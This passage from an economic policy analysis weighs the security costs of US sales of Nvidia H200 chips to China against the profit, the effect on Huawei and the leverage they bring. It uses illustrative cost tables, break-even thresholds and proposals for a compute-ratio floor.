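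Estimates are even larger for catastrophes that kill people. At $13 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost $4,400 trillion. A sale that raised the probability of this by one in a million would have an expected cost of $4.4 billion, twice the cost to America of a 0.1 percentage point increase in the risk of a war over Taiwan.

The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument starts from heavy tails, which are probabilities that shrink slowly as the damage grows. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a chance of one in 10,000, and that each disaster ten times as large is only five times less likely. The expected losses are then:

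- $1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million
- $10 trillion × 1/50,000 = $200 million
- $100 trillion × 1/250,000 = $400 million

Each larger disaster adds more than the last, so the total has no limit. If each were instead twenty times less likely than the one before, the amounts would be $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, and the total would never pass $200 million.

Weitzman argued that ignorance produces heavy tails. Extreme events are rare, so researchers have little data on how widely outcomes can vary, and their forecasts have to allow for far more variation than anyone has seen. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar matters more and more as people approach destitution. Together, these assumptions imply that society should give up an infinite amount to avoid a small risk of ruin, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". He did not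 think anyone should spend an infinite amount, so he limited the result by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depended mostly on that value.

AI fits Weitzman's description at least as well as the climate does. Researchers have temperature records going back millions of years, whereas nobody has observed a contest between countries with superhuman AI. His examples of comparable dangers included pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems.

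Nordhaus objected that the infinite result comes from the assumptions. If there is some limit to how bad an outcome can be for people, the expected loss is finite even with heavy tails. He also pointed out that societies routinely accept small risks of disaster. For example, they don't spend most of their income on watching for asteroids. The economist Robert Pindyck added that a country facing several possible catastrophes can't give up half its income to prevent each one. Preventing harm from a chip sale would take money and attention that the country also needs for preventing pandemics and nuclear accidents.

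For chips, the choice of probability is a more practical problem. No evidence distinguishes a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, but the first makes a sale a thousand times as costly as the second. An analyst who opposes a sale can always pick a probability high enough to rule it out. Weitzman would reply that leaving the risk out sets its probability at zero, which has no better evidence behind it.

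Selling and refusing to sell could also both lead to extreme outcomes. A sale could help China gain permanent dominance, but refusing one could provoke a nuclear war or speed up an American project that takes dangerous shortcuts to keep its lead. Someone who counts a one-in-a-million risk from selling therefore has to explain why the risk from refusing isn't just as large. Climate policy doesn't have this problem, because emitting less carbon makes extreme warming less likely.

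A wrong decision to sell is also less dangerous because Washington can stop approving licences within weeks and the H200s already in China will become outdated. These protections fail only if something irreversible happens while the chips are still useful, so the extreme case for refusing a sale depends on a forecast that AI will be dangerous enough to cause this by about 2030.

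## What the seller's country gains from selling

Supporters of chip sales say that the sales earn profits for American companies, take business from Huawei, and make Chinese developers depend on a supply that Washington could cut off. The net cost of a sale is the security loss minus the value of these gains.

### Profit instead of revenue

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter was a gain of $2.4 billion only if the chips would otherwise have gone to waste. If Nvidia could have sold them to someone else, or used the same factory capacity for other chips, the gain was the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned otherwise. The table shows four possibilities for the 89,000 H200s that this revenue might represent. The amounts are illustrative, and the third row uses Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of about 75%.

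| Where the chips came from | Gain from selling them to China |
|---|---|
| Existing stock that nobody else wanted | $2.4 billion |
| Existing stock that Americans would have bought at $20,000 each | $0.6 billion |
| New production, with factory capacity to spare | $1.8 billion |
| New production in place of Blackwell B200s | About zero |

In the last row, the H200s use memory that could have gone into about 67,000 B200s. At 2025 American server prices, those B200s would have brought in roughly $2.5 billion.

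Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed for China, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

The government's 25% charge doesn't add to these gains. On $2.4 billion it comes to $600 million, and if Nvidia pays it out of its own margin, the money only moves from shareholders to the Treasury. Listing $2.4 billion for Nvidia and $600 million for the government would count the $600 million twice. The country gains from the charge only to the extent that foreigners pay it. If foreign investors owned a fifth of Nvidia, for example, $120 million would come from them. Chinese buyers might also pay more because of the charge, but Nvidia's revenue already includes whatever they pay.

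CEPA, a Washington think tank, opposed the Biden administration's controls partly on the grounds that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. That may be true of small suppliers, but it seems unlikely for Nvidia in 2026. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, the licensed Hopper sales were 2% of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, three times its operating expenses, which suggests that it wasn't short of money for research. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre compute to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

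The potential market is much larger than these sales. Jensen Huang estimated it at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results from a year earlier. Sales of that size would earn $37 billion in gross profit at Nvidia's usual margin. But at $27,000 each, $50 billion would buy about 1.9 million H200s a year, twice the cap in the January rule, so the security loss would grow too.

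The largest published estimate of what export controls cost American companies comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on trade blacklists such as the Entity List. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, the suppliers' shares lost 2.5% more than general market movements would predict, measured from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and the suppliers found no replacement customers over the next three years.

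The $130 billion is a loss in share value, which reflects all the profits investors expect in the future. At a 5% return, it corresponds to about $6.5 billion a year. It also includes lost business that the controls didn't ban. Suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers who weren't on the lists, perhaps because they feared that their goods would reach blacklisted companies or that more controls were coming.

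CSIS's *Collateral Damage* and CEPA both draw on the New York study, so neither independently supports its findings. The study's result on replacement customers clearly doesn't apply to Nvidia, whose total revenue doubled in a year with little of the growth coming from China.

### Whether bans feed Huawei

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang often argued that American bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He told investors that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* in Tom's Hardware.

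Brookings argues that if Chinese companies can't get American chips, Huawei gains customers and has more reason to invest. Huawei also sells phones and other devices throughout Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and Brookings expects future AI to run partly on such devices and partly in data centres. If Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, buyers in those regions might choose Huawei for both devices and data centres. Brookings therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

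To measure this gain, an analyst needs to know what share of the sale replaces Huawei chips (s) and how many chips Huawei will later fail to make for each order it loses now (r). The sale reduces the total compute China gets over time only if:

s > 1 / (1 + r)

If Huawei makes one fewer chip later for each chip order it loses, selling reduces China's total chip supply only when more than half of the chips sold replace Huawei chips. If only a tenth do, each lost order has to reduce Huawei's later output by more than nine chips. The formula values a chip in 2030 the same as one today, which someone who expects AI to be decisive before then would reject.

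The share was probably small in 2026, because a memory shortage kept Huawei from meeting demand, even in the autumn. A company that can't meet demand can lose an order to Nvidia and sell the same chip to another customer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The shortage also weakens the argument about Africa and Latin America, because Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export.

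Critics of the sales also reply that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. China's planning agency insisted on approving each H200 purchase individually, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. AsiaOne reports that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Under these rules, H200s enter China mainly for training, which Chinese chips do worst, so the imports take few orders from Huawei.

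Sales figures for 2026 show no sign that the American approvals slowed Huawei down. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 34% in the first half of the year and Huawei's at 28%, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that, by IDC's count, Huawei's shipments rose 86% from a year earlier, to 572,000 units, while Nvidia's fell 44%, to 678,000. Hardly any licensed H200s had arrived by then, so Nvidia's total must consist mostly of other products, which Huang presumably excluded from his "zero".

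In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). All these comparisons probably overstate Huawei's progress, because they measure sales rather than computing power. Li found Nvidia still ahead in the most demanding work (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

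Beijing never admitted the chips in large numbers, so these figures don't show whether large sales would hurt Huawei. A better test would compare the Huawei orders of companies that received about 10,000 H200s, such as ByteDance and Tencent, with those of similar companies that received none. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Research on earlier controls supports Brookings better. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese companies made up for lost American suppliers by finding new Chinese ones. They also bought more from foreign companies that the controls didn't cover, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment. So the original bans probably helped Huawei and its suppliers. But lifting a ban doesn't undo this, because Chinese officials have seen that Washington can stop sales whenever it likes.

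Selling weaker chips might achieve more of what Brookings wants. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which don't need a special licence, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to AsiaOne. If the companies use them to run models, the cards compete with Huawei's chips more directly than H200s do. They also let Nvidia earn money in China without selling the chips most useful for training.

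### Dependence and leverage

Chinese developers who train models on Nvidia's chips usually write their programs for Nvidia's software. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing that code, so switching gets harder each year they stay on American chips. Supporters of sales count this as a gain because it keeps Chinese talent working on American tools and gives the US government something to withhold in a crisis.

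Chinese laboratories clearly have some dependence on Nvidia. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. An analyst could estimate the value of this dependence by asking the laboratories how long it would take them to switch away from Nvidia. If switching took six months, a sudden end to supply might delay their next models by up to six months, though they would keep using their existing chips in the meantime.

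The chips a buyer already has limit the seller's leverage. If a Chinese company buys the same number of H200s every year and each is useful for four years, it loses only a quarter of its working chips in the first year after a cutoff. A cutoff takes effect faster with rented compute, because an American company that owns a data centre in Malaysia can lock out a Chinese customer the same day. The November 2026 rule restricts this kind of access, so Washington is giving up some leverage to reduce the compute China can use now.

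The leverage from threatening a cutoff also grows only as the rival buys more. If China imported 10,000 H200s a year, it would barely notice a cutoff. If it imported 900,000, a cutoff would hurt, but the chips would also give China the computing power that opponents of the sale worry about. The sales that add the most leverage therefore also do the most damage if the threat fails. Beijing's import restrictions keep the leverage small by limiting purchases.

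Using the threat also makes other customers nervous. In the 1980s, a National Academies panel investigating export controls heard repeatedly in Europe that companies were switching away from American suppliers. The Los Angeles Times reports that this was partly because of delays and extra costs, but that the companies worried more about whether the United States was a reliable supplier. The United States had recently tried to stop sales of oil and gas equipment over its allies' objections.

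### The 1987 National Academies study

The panel's study estimated the economic cost of controls in detail. In an appendix, *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the consultant William Finan calculated that they cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

| Component | Cost in 1985 | How Finan estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | $5.9 billion | About 10% of exports to allies that needed individual licences, with other rates for other trade |
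| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion | A tenth of the goods that Western Europe and Japan sold there without special licences |
| Paperwork | $0.5 billion | A survey of companies |
| Less research | $0.5 billion | The share of lost sales that companies would have spent on research |
| Refused licences | $0.5 billion | The value of the refused orders |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion | 6.2% of lost sales |

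The 10% rate came from a single industry, analytical instruments. American officials had loosened and then tightened their reading of the shared rules on these instruments, and exports of them had changed by 7–12%. Finan applied the middle of that range to other industries, then adjusted it for different destinations using scores based partly on interviews. The estimate of 188,000 lost jobs is the $7.3 billion of lost exports multiplied by 25,800 jobs per billion.

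Finan called the total very conservative because it left out long-term effects, such as foreign customers who avoid American parts for good. But it also counts some money twice. Finan values the lost exports at full price, which already includes the profit and research spending that he adds separately. If we count only the lost profits and the paperwork, the cost falls to about $1 billion. This assumes that the workers and factories would have produced something equally valuable instead. If many of the 188,000 people stayed unemployed, the cost was higher.

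Finan gave the security benefit no dollar value. In the appendix, Finan divided goods into four levels of military importance, by how strictly the United States and its allies controlled them, and assumed that the benefit of a control rises with the level. The graph of that benefit has no units. About 94% of licensed trade fell below the highest level, and 97% went to Western countries. Finan concluded that the controls cost most on the goods where they did least for security. This is a good reason to shorten the list of controlled goods, but it can't show whether the controls as a whole were worth $9.3 billion.

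According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon estimated in its studies that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the forbidden technology, and that matching the resulting advances would cost the United States $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion. Both ends of the American range are exactly 14.6 times the corresponding Soviet saving, so the Pentagon seems to have multiplied by a fixed number instead of pricing particular countermeasures.

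The panel questioned these estimates and said the Defense Department had refused to supply the data behind them. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties" because its members included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. They also included a former defence secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency, and the chairman had run the Air Force.

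If the Pentagon's range was a yearly amount, Finan's $9.3 billion falls inside it, and the benefit of the controls might roughly have equaled their cost. If the cost was $1 billion, the benefit would have far exceeded it. The panel had reason to reject numbers it couldn't check, but rejecting them left it with a dollar figure for the cost of the controls and none for the benefit.

Estimates of the current controls have the same gap. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, models the revenue, research and jobs that American chip companies would lose under four degrees of separation from China. Crosignani and colleagues say that no systematic evidence weighs such losses against the possible gains in national security. Companies publish their revenue and investors price their shares every day, while much of the evidence about Chinese military AI is secret.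 Opponents of the controls can therefore cite figures and look more rigorous, even though the unmeasured harm to national security from selling may be larger.

### When a sale leaves the seller better off

The seller's country gains overall from a sale if the profit, the damage to the rival's chip industry and the leverage are together worth more than the security loss. Whether they are depends heavily on what the buyer would have done without the chips.

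If the buyer would otherwise have smuggled in other Nvidia chips, the sale adds no compute to China, so it does little harm. It also brings little extra profit, because Nvidia would have sold the smuggled chips anyway, to whoever passed them on.

If Huawei could have filled the order, the United States almost certainly gains from the sale. China's compute stays the same, Nvidia earns money that would have gone to Huawei, and Huawei has less to invest. The gain is smaller if Beijing makes up Huawei's loss with subsidies.

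If the buyer had no alternative, all the chips add to Chinese compute, and the United States gains from the sale only if the profit exceeds the harm. For the 89,000 H200s, with a decisiveness of 1 and the installed stocks used earlier, a profit of $1.8 billion covers the loss if the stake is below about $860 billion. Leverage could raise that limit. If dependence on American chips lowered the annual risk of a war over Taiwan by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth another $2.1 billion a year to the United States. Counting one year of that benefit would raise the limit to about $1.9 trillion.

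In 2026 most Chinese buyers seem to have been unable to get Huawei chips instead, because Huawei didn't have enough memory to meet demand. If Chinese factories start making enough memory, selling chips to China will do less harm and take more business from Huawei, but Beijing will also have less reason to let the chips in.

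## One sale priced from end to end

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the October 2026 quarter are a convenient example for the full calculation from chips to dollars, because the revenue is public and shipments have stopped. Apart from the revenue and the reported price per chip, all the values used here are illustrative.

### Chips and compute

At around $27,000 per H200, the order comes to about 89,000 chips, or the same number of H100-equivalents. The price comes from Reuters reporting in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order as China demand jumps* (2025) and varies with order size. Some of the chips may have been GH200s, which combine the same kind of AI chip with an Nvidia central processor. GH200s made up about a seventh of the company's Hopper stock at the end of 2025.

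This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reports were waiting in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, far below any reported price. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of that stockpile as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high. The price matters less, because doubling it would only halve the number of chips, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the later steps.

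### Low, middle and high values

**Counterfactual.** The first input is the share of the 89,000 chips that gave China compute it wouldn't otherwise have had. The middle value is 75%, because Huawei couldn't meet demand and black-market prices were high. The low value, 25%, assumes that most buyers would have smuggled or rented equivalent chips. The high value is 100%.

**Change in the ratio.** China had about 4.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including rented capacity, so 89,000 more would raise its total by 2.1%. The low value, 1.4%, is based on the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute. The high value, 4.2%, would apply if all the chips went to a single national project with half the country's compute, which is unlikely here because they went to several companies.

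**Decisiveness.** The contest function uses compute directly, so the calculation doesn't need to convert it into months. The middle value assumes a decisiveness of 1 and an American advantage of 8:1, so each 1% added to China's compute lowers America's chance of prevailing by 0.099 percentage points. The low value assumes a decisiveness of 0.1, at which compute hardly affects who prevails. The high value assumes a contest between the two countries' largest AI projects, with a ratio of 2:1 and a decisiveness of 2.2. Alekseev and Lin's estimate of 0.5 for military goods would give 0.096 points at 8:1, almost the same as the middle value.

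The low value for the stake, $1 trillion, is about one year of American military spending. The middle value, $10 trillion, is close to the $11 trillion implied by American military budgets if existing weapons are not counted. The high value, $100 trillion, is somewhat above the $80 trillion implied if they are counted.

| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips that adds to China's compute | 25% | 75% | 100% |
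| Rise in China's compute if they all do | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Fall in America's chance for each 1% rise, in percentage points | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.323 |
| Stake | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| **Cost of the sale** | **$87 million** | **$15.6 billion** | **$1.36 trillion** |

In the middle case, China's compute rises by 1.6% (75% of 2.1%), which lowers the ratio from 8.1 to about 8.0. America's chance of prevailing falls by 0.156 percentage points. With $10 trillion at stake, that costs $15.6 billion, or 6.5 times the revenue. The high estimate is about 16,000 times the low one.

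### Why the results spread so widely

The factor of 16,000 comes from multiplying the ranges of four inputs. The high stake is 100 times the low one, and the ranges for the other three inputs span factors of 13, 4 and 3.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. On a base-10 scale, a range spanning a factor of 100 has a length of 2, and one spanning a factor of 4 has a length of 0.6. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the result on this scale is the sum of their variances, each proportional to the square of that input's length. The squared lengths are 4.00 for the stake, 1.25 for decisiveness, 0.36 for the counterfactual and 0.23 for the change in the ratio, which total 5.84. The stake therefore accounts for 4.00 ÷ 5.84, or about 69%, of the variance.

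| Input | High ÷ low | Share of variance | Cost if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 4 | 6% | $5–21 billion |
| Change in the ratio | 3 | 4% | $10–31 billion |
| Decisiveness | 13 | 21% | $4–51 billion |
| Stake | 100 | 69% | $1.6–156 billion |

Most public argument about chip sales is about chip counts, smuggling and Huawei's output. These account for only a tenth of the variance in this example, so a perfect count of Chinese chips would leave the estimates almost as far apart. Chip counts would matter more for a much larger order, or for an analyst who has already settled on a stake.

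Independent inputs rarely all fall at the same end of their ranges. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a 90% chance of falling within its range, the total has a 90% chance of falling between $0.7 billion and $175 billion. That is a factor of 260 instead of 16,000.

The inputs tend to move together. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years will probably think that the stake is enormous, that compute decides the outcome and that the largest project matters more than the national total. A sceptic tends to choose low values for all three. The next table shows what happens if every pair of inputs has the same correlation, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly.

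| Correlation | 90% range | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.7–175 billion | $45 billion |
| 0.5 | $0.2–560 billion | $190 billion |
| 1 | $0.09–1,360 billion | $800 billion |

The median is about $11 billion in every row. The average rises because a few very high estimates pull it up, and correlation makes those more likely. An official who uses the average as the cost of the sale can therefore quadruple that cost by assuming a correlation of 0.5, without changing the range of any input. The averages also depend on the shape of the curve far beyond the chosen ranges, where nobody has evidence.

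Epoch AI faced the same problem when it estimated smuggling. In its dealer-based method, two uncertain inputs compounded into a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch also found that treating different parts of 2025 as independent made the year's total look more certain than it was, so it added a shared source of error to all of them.

However, an analyst could put the stake at $100 trillion and decisiveness at 3 and still think the contest is between national stocks at 8:1. With a 2.1% rise in Chinese compute, the sale then costs $12 billion, less than in the middle case. With the same stake, the cost is $1.36 trillion if the contest is between the largest projects at 2:1. People who expect AI to be decisive therefore disagree mostly about how close the race is.

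### Published and implied estimates

Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for the power lost in this sale, but several positions imply one under a few assumptions.

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) implies a negative cost, since it says that limiting the sales would be "much worse" for both the economy and national security. It says American chipmakers should put the revenue from China into research. Nvidia similarly said in the BNN Bloomberg article that blocking all exports had undercut national security and helped only foreign competitors. Both views hold only if the long-run benefit to American chipmakers outweighs the harm from China having the compute.

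Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, is near the other end of the range. The Carnegie Endowment quotes his warning that exporting American hardware, combined with China's engineering and electricity, was "possibly decisive in the AI race". Doshi gave no number and was talking about the policy, not one quarter's sales. Suppose he meant that selling the 2 million H200s Chinese companies had ordered would lower America's chance of prevailing by ten percentage points. With $10 trillion at stake, that would cost $1 trillion, and the October quarter's sales would account for about $45 billion of it.

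| Position | Cost of the October sales | Status | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Below zero | Implied | Revenue from China keeps American chipmakers ahead |
| Washington's 25% charge | $0.6 billion | Implied | The charge equals the harm |
| Alekseev and Lin's method, applied to chips | $1–20 billion a year | Illustrative | How much of China's military strength comes from compute |
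| Doshi | $45 billion | Implied, with an invented probability | Ten percentage points for 2 million chips |

The positive figures differ by a factor of 75, much less than the factor of 16,000 between the low and high cases. The gap is smaller partly because the table omits the most extreme views, which imply costs from zero to more than $1 trillion.

### Break-even analysis

Officials deciding on a licence need to know whether the cost is larger than the gain, not its exact size. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 71.3% for its 2026 fiscal year. If it earned that margin on the Hopper chips and nobody else wanted the factory capacity, the United States gained about $1.7 billion from the sale.

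The break-even increase in the probability of a disaster is the gain from the sale divided by the cost of the disaster. For a gain of $1.7 billion and a war that costs the world $10 trillion, it is 0.017 percentage points, or about one in 5,900. If the sale raised the chance of war by more than that, it would do more harm than good.

| Disaster | Cost | Rise in probability that cancels the gain |
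|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan, world losses | $10 trillion | 1 in 5,900 |
| War over Taiwan, American losses only | $2.1 trillion | 1 in 1,200 |
| Loss of a tenth of American income forever | $80 trillion | 1 in 47,000 |
| Death of all Americans | $4,400 trillion | 1 in 2.6 million |

These thresholds give people who disagree about the sale something specific to argue about, though they don't show whether the sale crosses them. Even counting only American losses, a supporter has to believe that 89,000 chips raise the chance of a war by less than one in 1,200. That belief seems easy to defend for a sale of this size, but no one can judge whether the increase is less than one in 2.6 million.

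By the same method, with middle values for everything else, the cost equals the gain at a stake of $1.1 trillion, about 3.5% of a year's American GDP. Two analysts who put the stake at $5 trillion and $100 trillion should therefore both refuse the licence, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if the gains turned out to be much larger than $1.7 billion.

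If the four ranges are independent, the cost exceeds the gain in about 86% of cases. But the ranges exclude a cost of exactly zero, which some well-informed sceptics believe is correct. An official who gave the sceptics an even chance of being right would halve the probability that the sale does more harm than good, to 43%. That official might still refuse the sale because the average cost would be about $23 billion, though that average depends mostly on a few very bad outcomes.

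### Other ways to bound the cost

The offset cost of this sale is about $13.6 billion to restore the national compute ratio, or 1% of the $1.36 trillion in the high case. If the United States can buy back its advantage, most of the high estimate therefore disappears.

The ceiling is even lower under the assumptions behind the high case. If the contest is between each country's largest project, and the American one leads 2:1 in compute, it can keep that ratio by adding two chips for each one the Chinese project gains. At the same price per unit of compute, that costs $3.4 billion. Anyone who defends an estimate of $1 trillion on these assumptions has to argue that the extra American chips would arrive too late or couldn't undo the harm.

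Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose officials see an even chance that the sale does no harm, because the buyers would have found equivalent chips elsewhere, and an even chance that it does $3 billion of harm. Selling is then worth $0.2 billion on average, which is the $1.7 billion benefit minus $1.5 billion of expected harm. If officials could find out first, they would sell only in the harmless case, for an average of $0.85 billion. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.65 billion for the answer, far more than a survey of chip dealers and customs records would cost.

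The stake accounts for most of the variance, but investigation is unlikely to narrow it much. Investigators can learn more about the counterfactual, and what they learn can also change the decision, because the counterfactual can reduce the cost to zero. Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling with two methods, each of which gave a 90% range spanning a factor of nine or ten. Combining them narrowed the range to a factor of between five and six. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page now includes a public database that estimates where AI chips are from customs and production data. A government has better access to such records, and can ask cloud companies how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

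**Choices that limit regret.** Officials can also look for a policy with low regret in every case, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the one they would have chosen had they known the facts. The next table compares three policies in four cases, with figures in billions of dollars. The first three cases are the low, middle and high estimates. The fourth assumes ITIF is right, so the sale does no harm and refusing it costs the United States $5 billion by strengthening Chinese chipmakers. The third policy is to sell the chips and restore the compute ratio with extra American chips, which costs a net $3.4 billion if those chips earn back three-quarters of their price.

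| Policy | Low cost | Middle cost | High cost | Refusing does harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0 | 13.9 | 1,355 | 0 | 1,355 |
| Refuse | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Sell and restore the ratio | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Selling and restoring the ratio is not the best policy in any single case, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. Without the fourth case, refusing would have the smallest, at $1.6 billion. The table also assumes that the extra American chips fully undo the harm, which is least certain in the high case.

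Washington can more easily limit the harm from a mistaken approval by approving chips in stages. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that around ten Chinese companies received licences for up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. The October quarter's sales used about 12% of that allowance. If the government released the rest in small batches and reviewed the evidence before each one, a mistake would affect one batch instead of the full 750,000 chips.

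### Rules based on a compute ratio

Some proposals use no dollar figure and instead set a minimum ratio of American to Chinese compute, below which sales to China stop. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed one in August 2025 in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which he chairs. The rule would cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's, based on a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies. The United States would also sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best China can mass-produce.

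In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) suggest a looser target of about 8 or 9 to 1. They put the current ratio at between 9:1 and 12:1, so their target would leave room for substantial exports. But their limit on quality is stricter, since exported chips could be no better than China's widely available ones. By their figures, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so it would fail their quality test however far ahead the United States was, and it would probably fail Moolenaar's too.

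A floor implies a dollar value for the stake, even though it isn't stated in dollars. It is justified if it stops sales where the harm from the next chip equals the profit on it, about $19,000 at Nvidia's margin. Setting the harm per H100-equivalent in the contest formula equal to $19,000 therefore gives the stake that would justify each floor. The table assumes that the United States has 34 million H100-equivalents and that every exported chip adds to China's total.

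| Floor | Implied stake if decisiveness is 1 | Implied stake if decisiveness is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 (Moolenaar) | $0.79 trillion | $22 trillion |
| 9:1 (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | $0.81 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 8:1 (Phillips-Robins and Tan) | $0.83 trillion | $14 trillion |

With a decisiveness of 1, the harm per chip is slightly lower at 8:1 than at 10:1, so someone who accepts that value has no reason to want a floor. The United States should refuse sales at any of these ratios if the stake is well above $0.8 trillion, and allow them if it is well below. A floor makes more sense when decisiveness is high, because each chip then does more harm as the race gets closer. With a decisiveness of 3, a chip sold at 8:1 does 56% more harm than one sold at 10:1.

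Moolenaar seems to hold the second view. In a December letter on the H200, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called aggregate compute "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development". On that view, the choice between a floor of 10:1 and one of 8:1 depends on whether the stake is $22 trillion or $14 trillion. That difference is small compared with the hundredfold range used above.

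### How measurement errors affect a ratio rule

Both proposals require officials to count Chinese compute, and the count depends on what they include. The next table shows how many more H100-equivalents China could import under each floor, using the estimates for the end of 2026 before adding the October order.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Total | Ratio | Room at 10:1 | Room at 9:1 | Room at 8:1 |
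|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, including rented capacity | 4.21 million | 8.1 | None | None | 40,000 |
| Everything except rented capacity | 3.18 million | 10.7 | 220,000 | 600,000 | 1.07 million |
| Only Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 2.24 million | 15.2 | 1.16 million | 1.54 million | 2.01 million |

The definition of China's total matters more than the choice between 8:1 and 10:1. None of the floors would have allowed the full October order on the broadest count, but even Moolenaar's would have allowed an order thirteen times as large on the narrowest. His letter defines the total as China's own chip production plus the chips sold to it. Read literally, that is the narrowest count, unless officials treat smuggled chips as sold.

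Published ratios vary too. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, includes a chart, sourced to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, that shows the United States with about 75% of advanced AI compute and China with 15%. Either proposal would rule out sales at that 5:1 ratio.

Under a 10:1 floor, overcounting the American stock by 10%, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, would also let China import 340,000 too many, nearly four times the October order. Such errors are plausible. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated 20 million for the end of 2025, and part of the difference may come from chips sold in the last months of the year.

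Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold. The gap is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, five times the October order. They also criticise Moolenaar's yearly estimate, because an error would affect a whole year of licences, and the exported chips would keep working long after officials corrected the error. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules tightened in 2023. More frequent estimates would help, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that American spy agencies are suited to this kind of commercial intelligence.

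Since errors are unavoidable, Phillips-Robins and Tan say officials have to choose which way to err. They recommend a conservative ratio if underestimating China is the greater danger, and a looser one if losing harmless sales is. That choice brings back the comparison of costs that the ratio was supposed to avoid. With the middle values above, wrongly blocking the October order would lose $1.7 billion, while wrongly allowing it would lose a net $13.9 billion, so a strict floor is better. With the low values, the sale does almost no harm, so a loose floor is better.

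A ratio rule also allows fewer Nvidia sales as Huawei produces more, even though each sale would then do less harm because buyers could turn to Huawei instead. If the United States adds 19.6 million H100-equivalents in a year, a 10:1 floor lets China add 1.96 million. Huawei's expected output and smuggling at its 2025 level would use up 1.36 million of that, leaving 600,000 for Nvidia. If Huawei doubled its output, Nvidia would have to stop selling to China.
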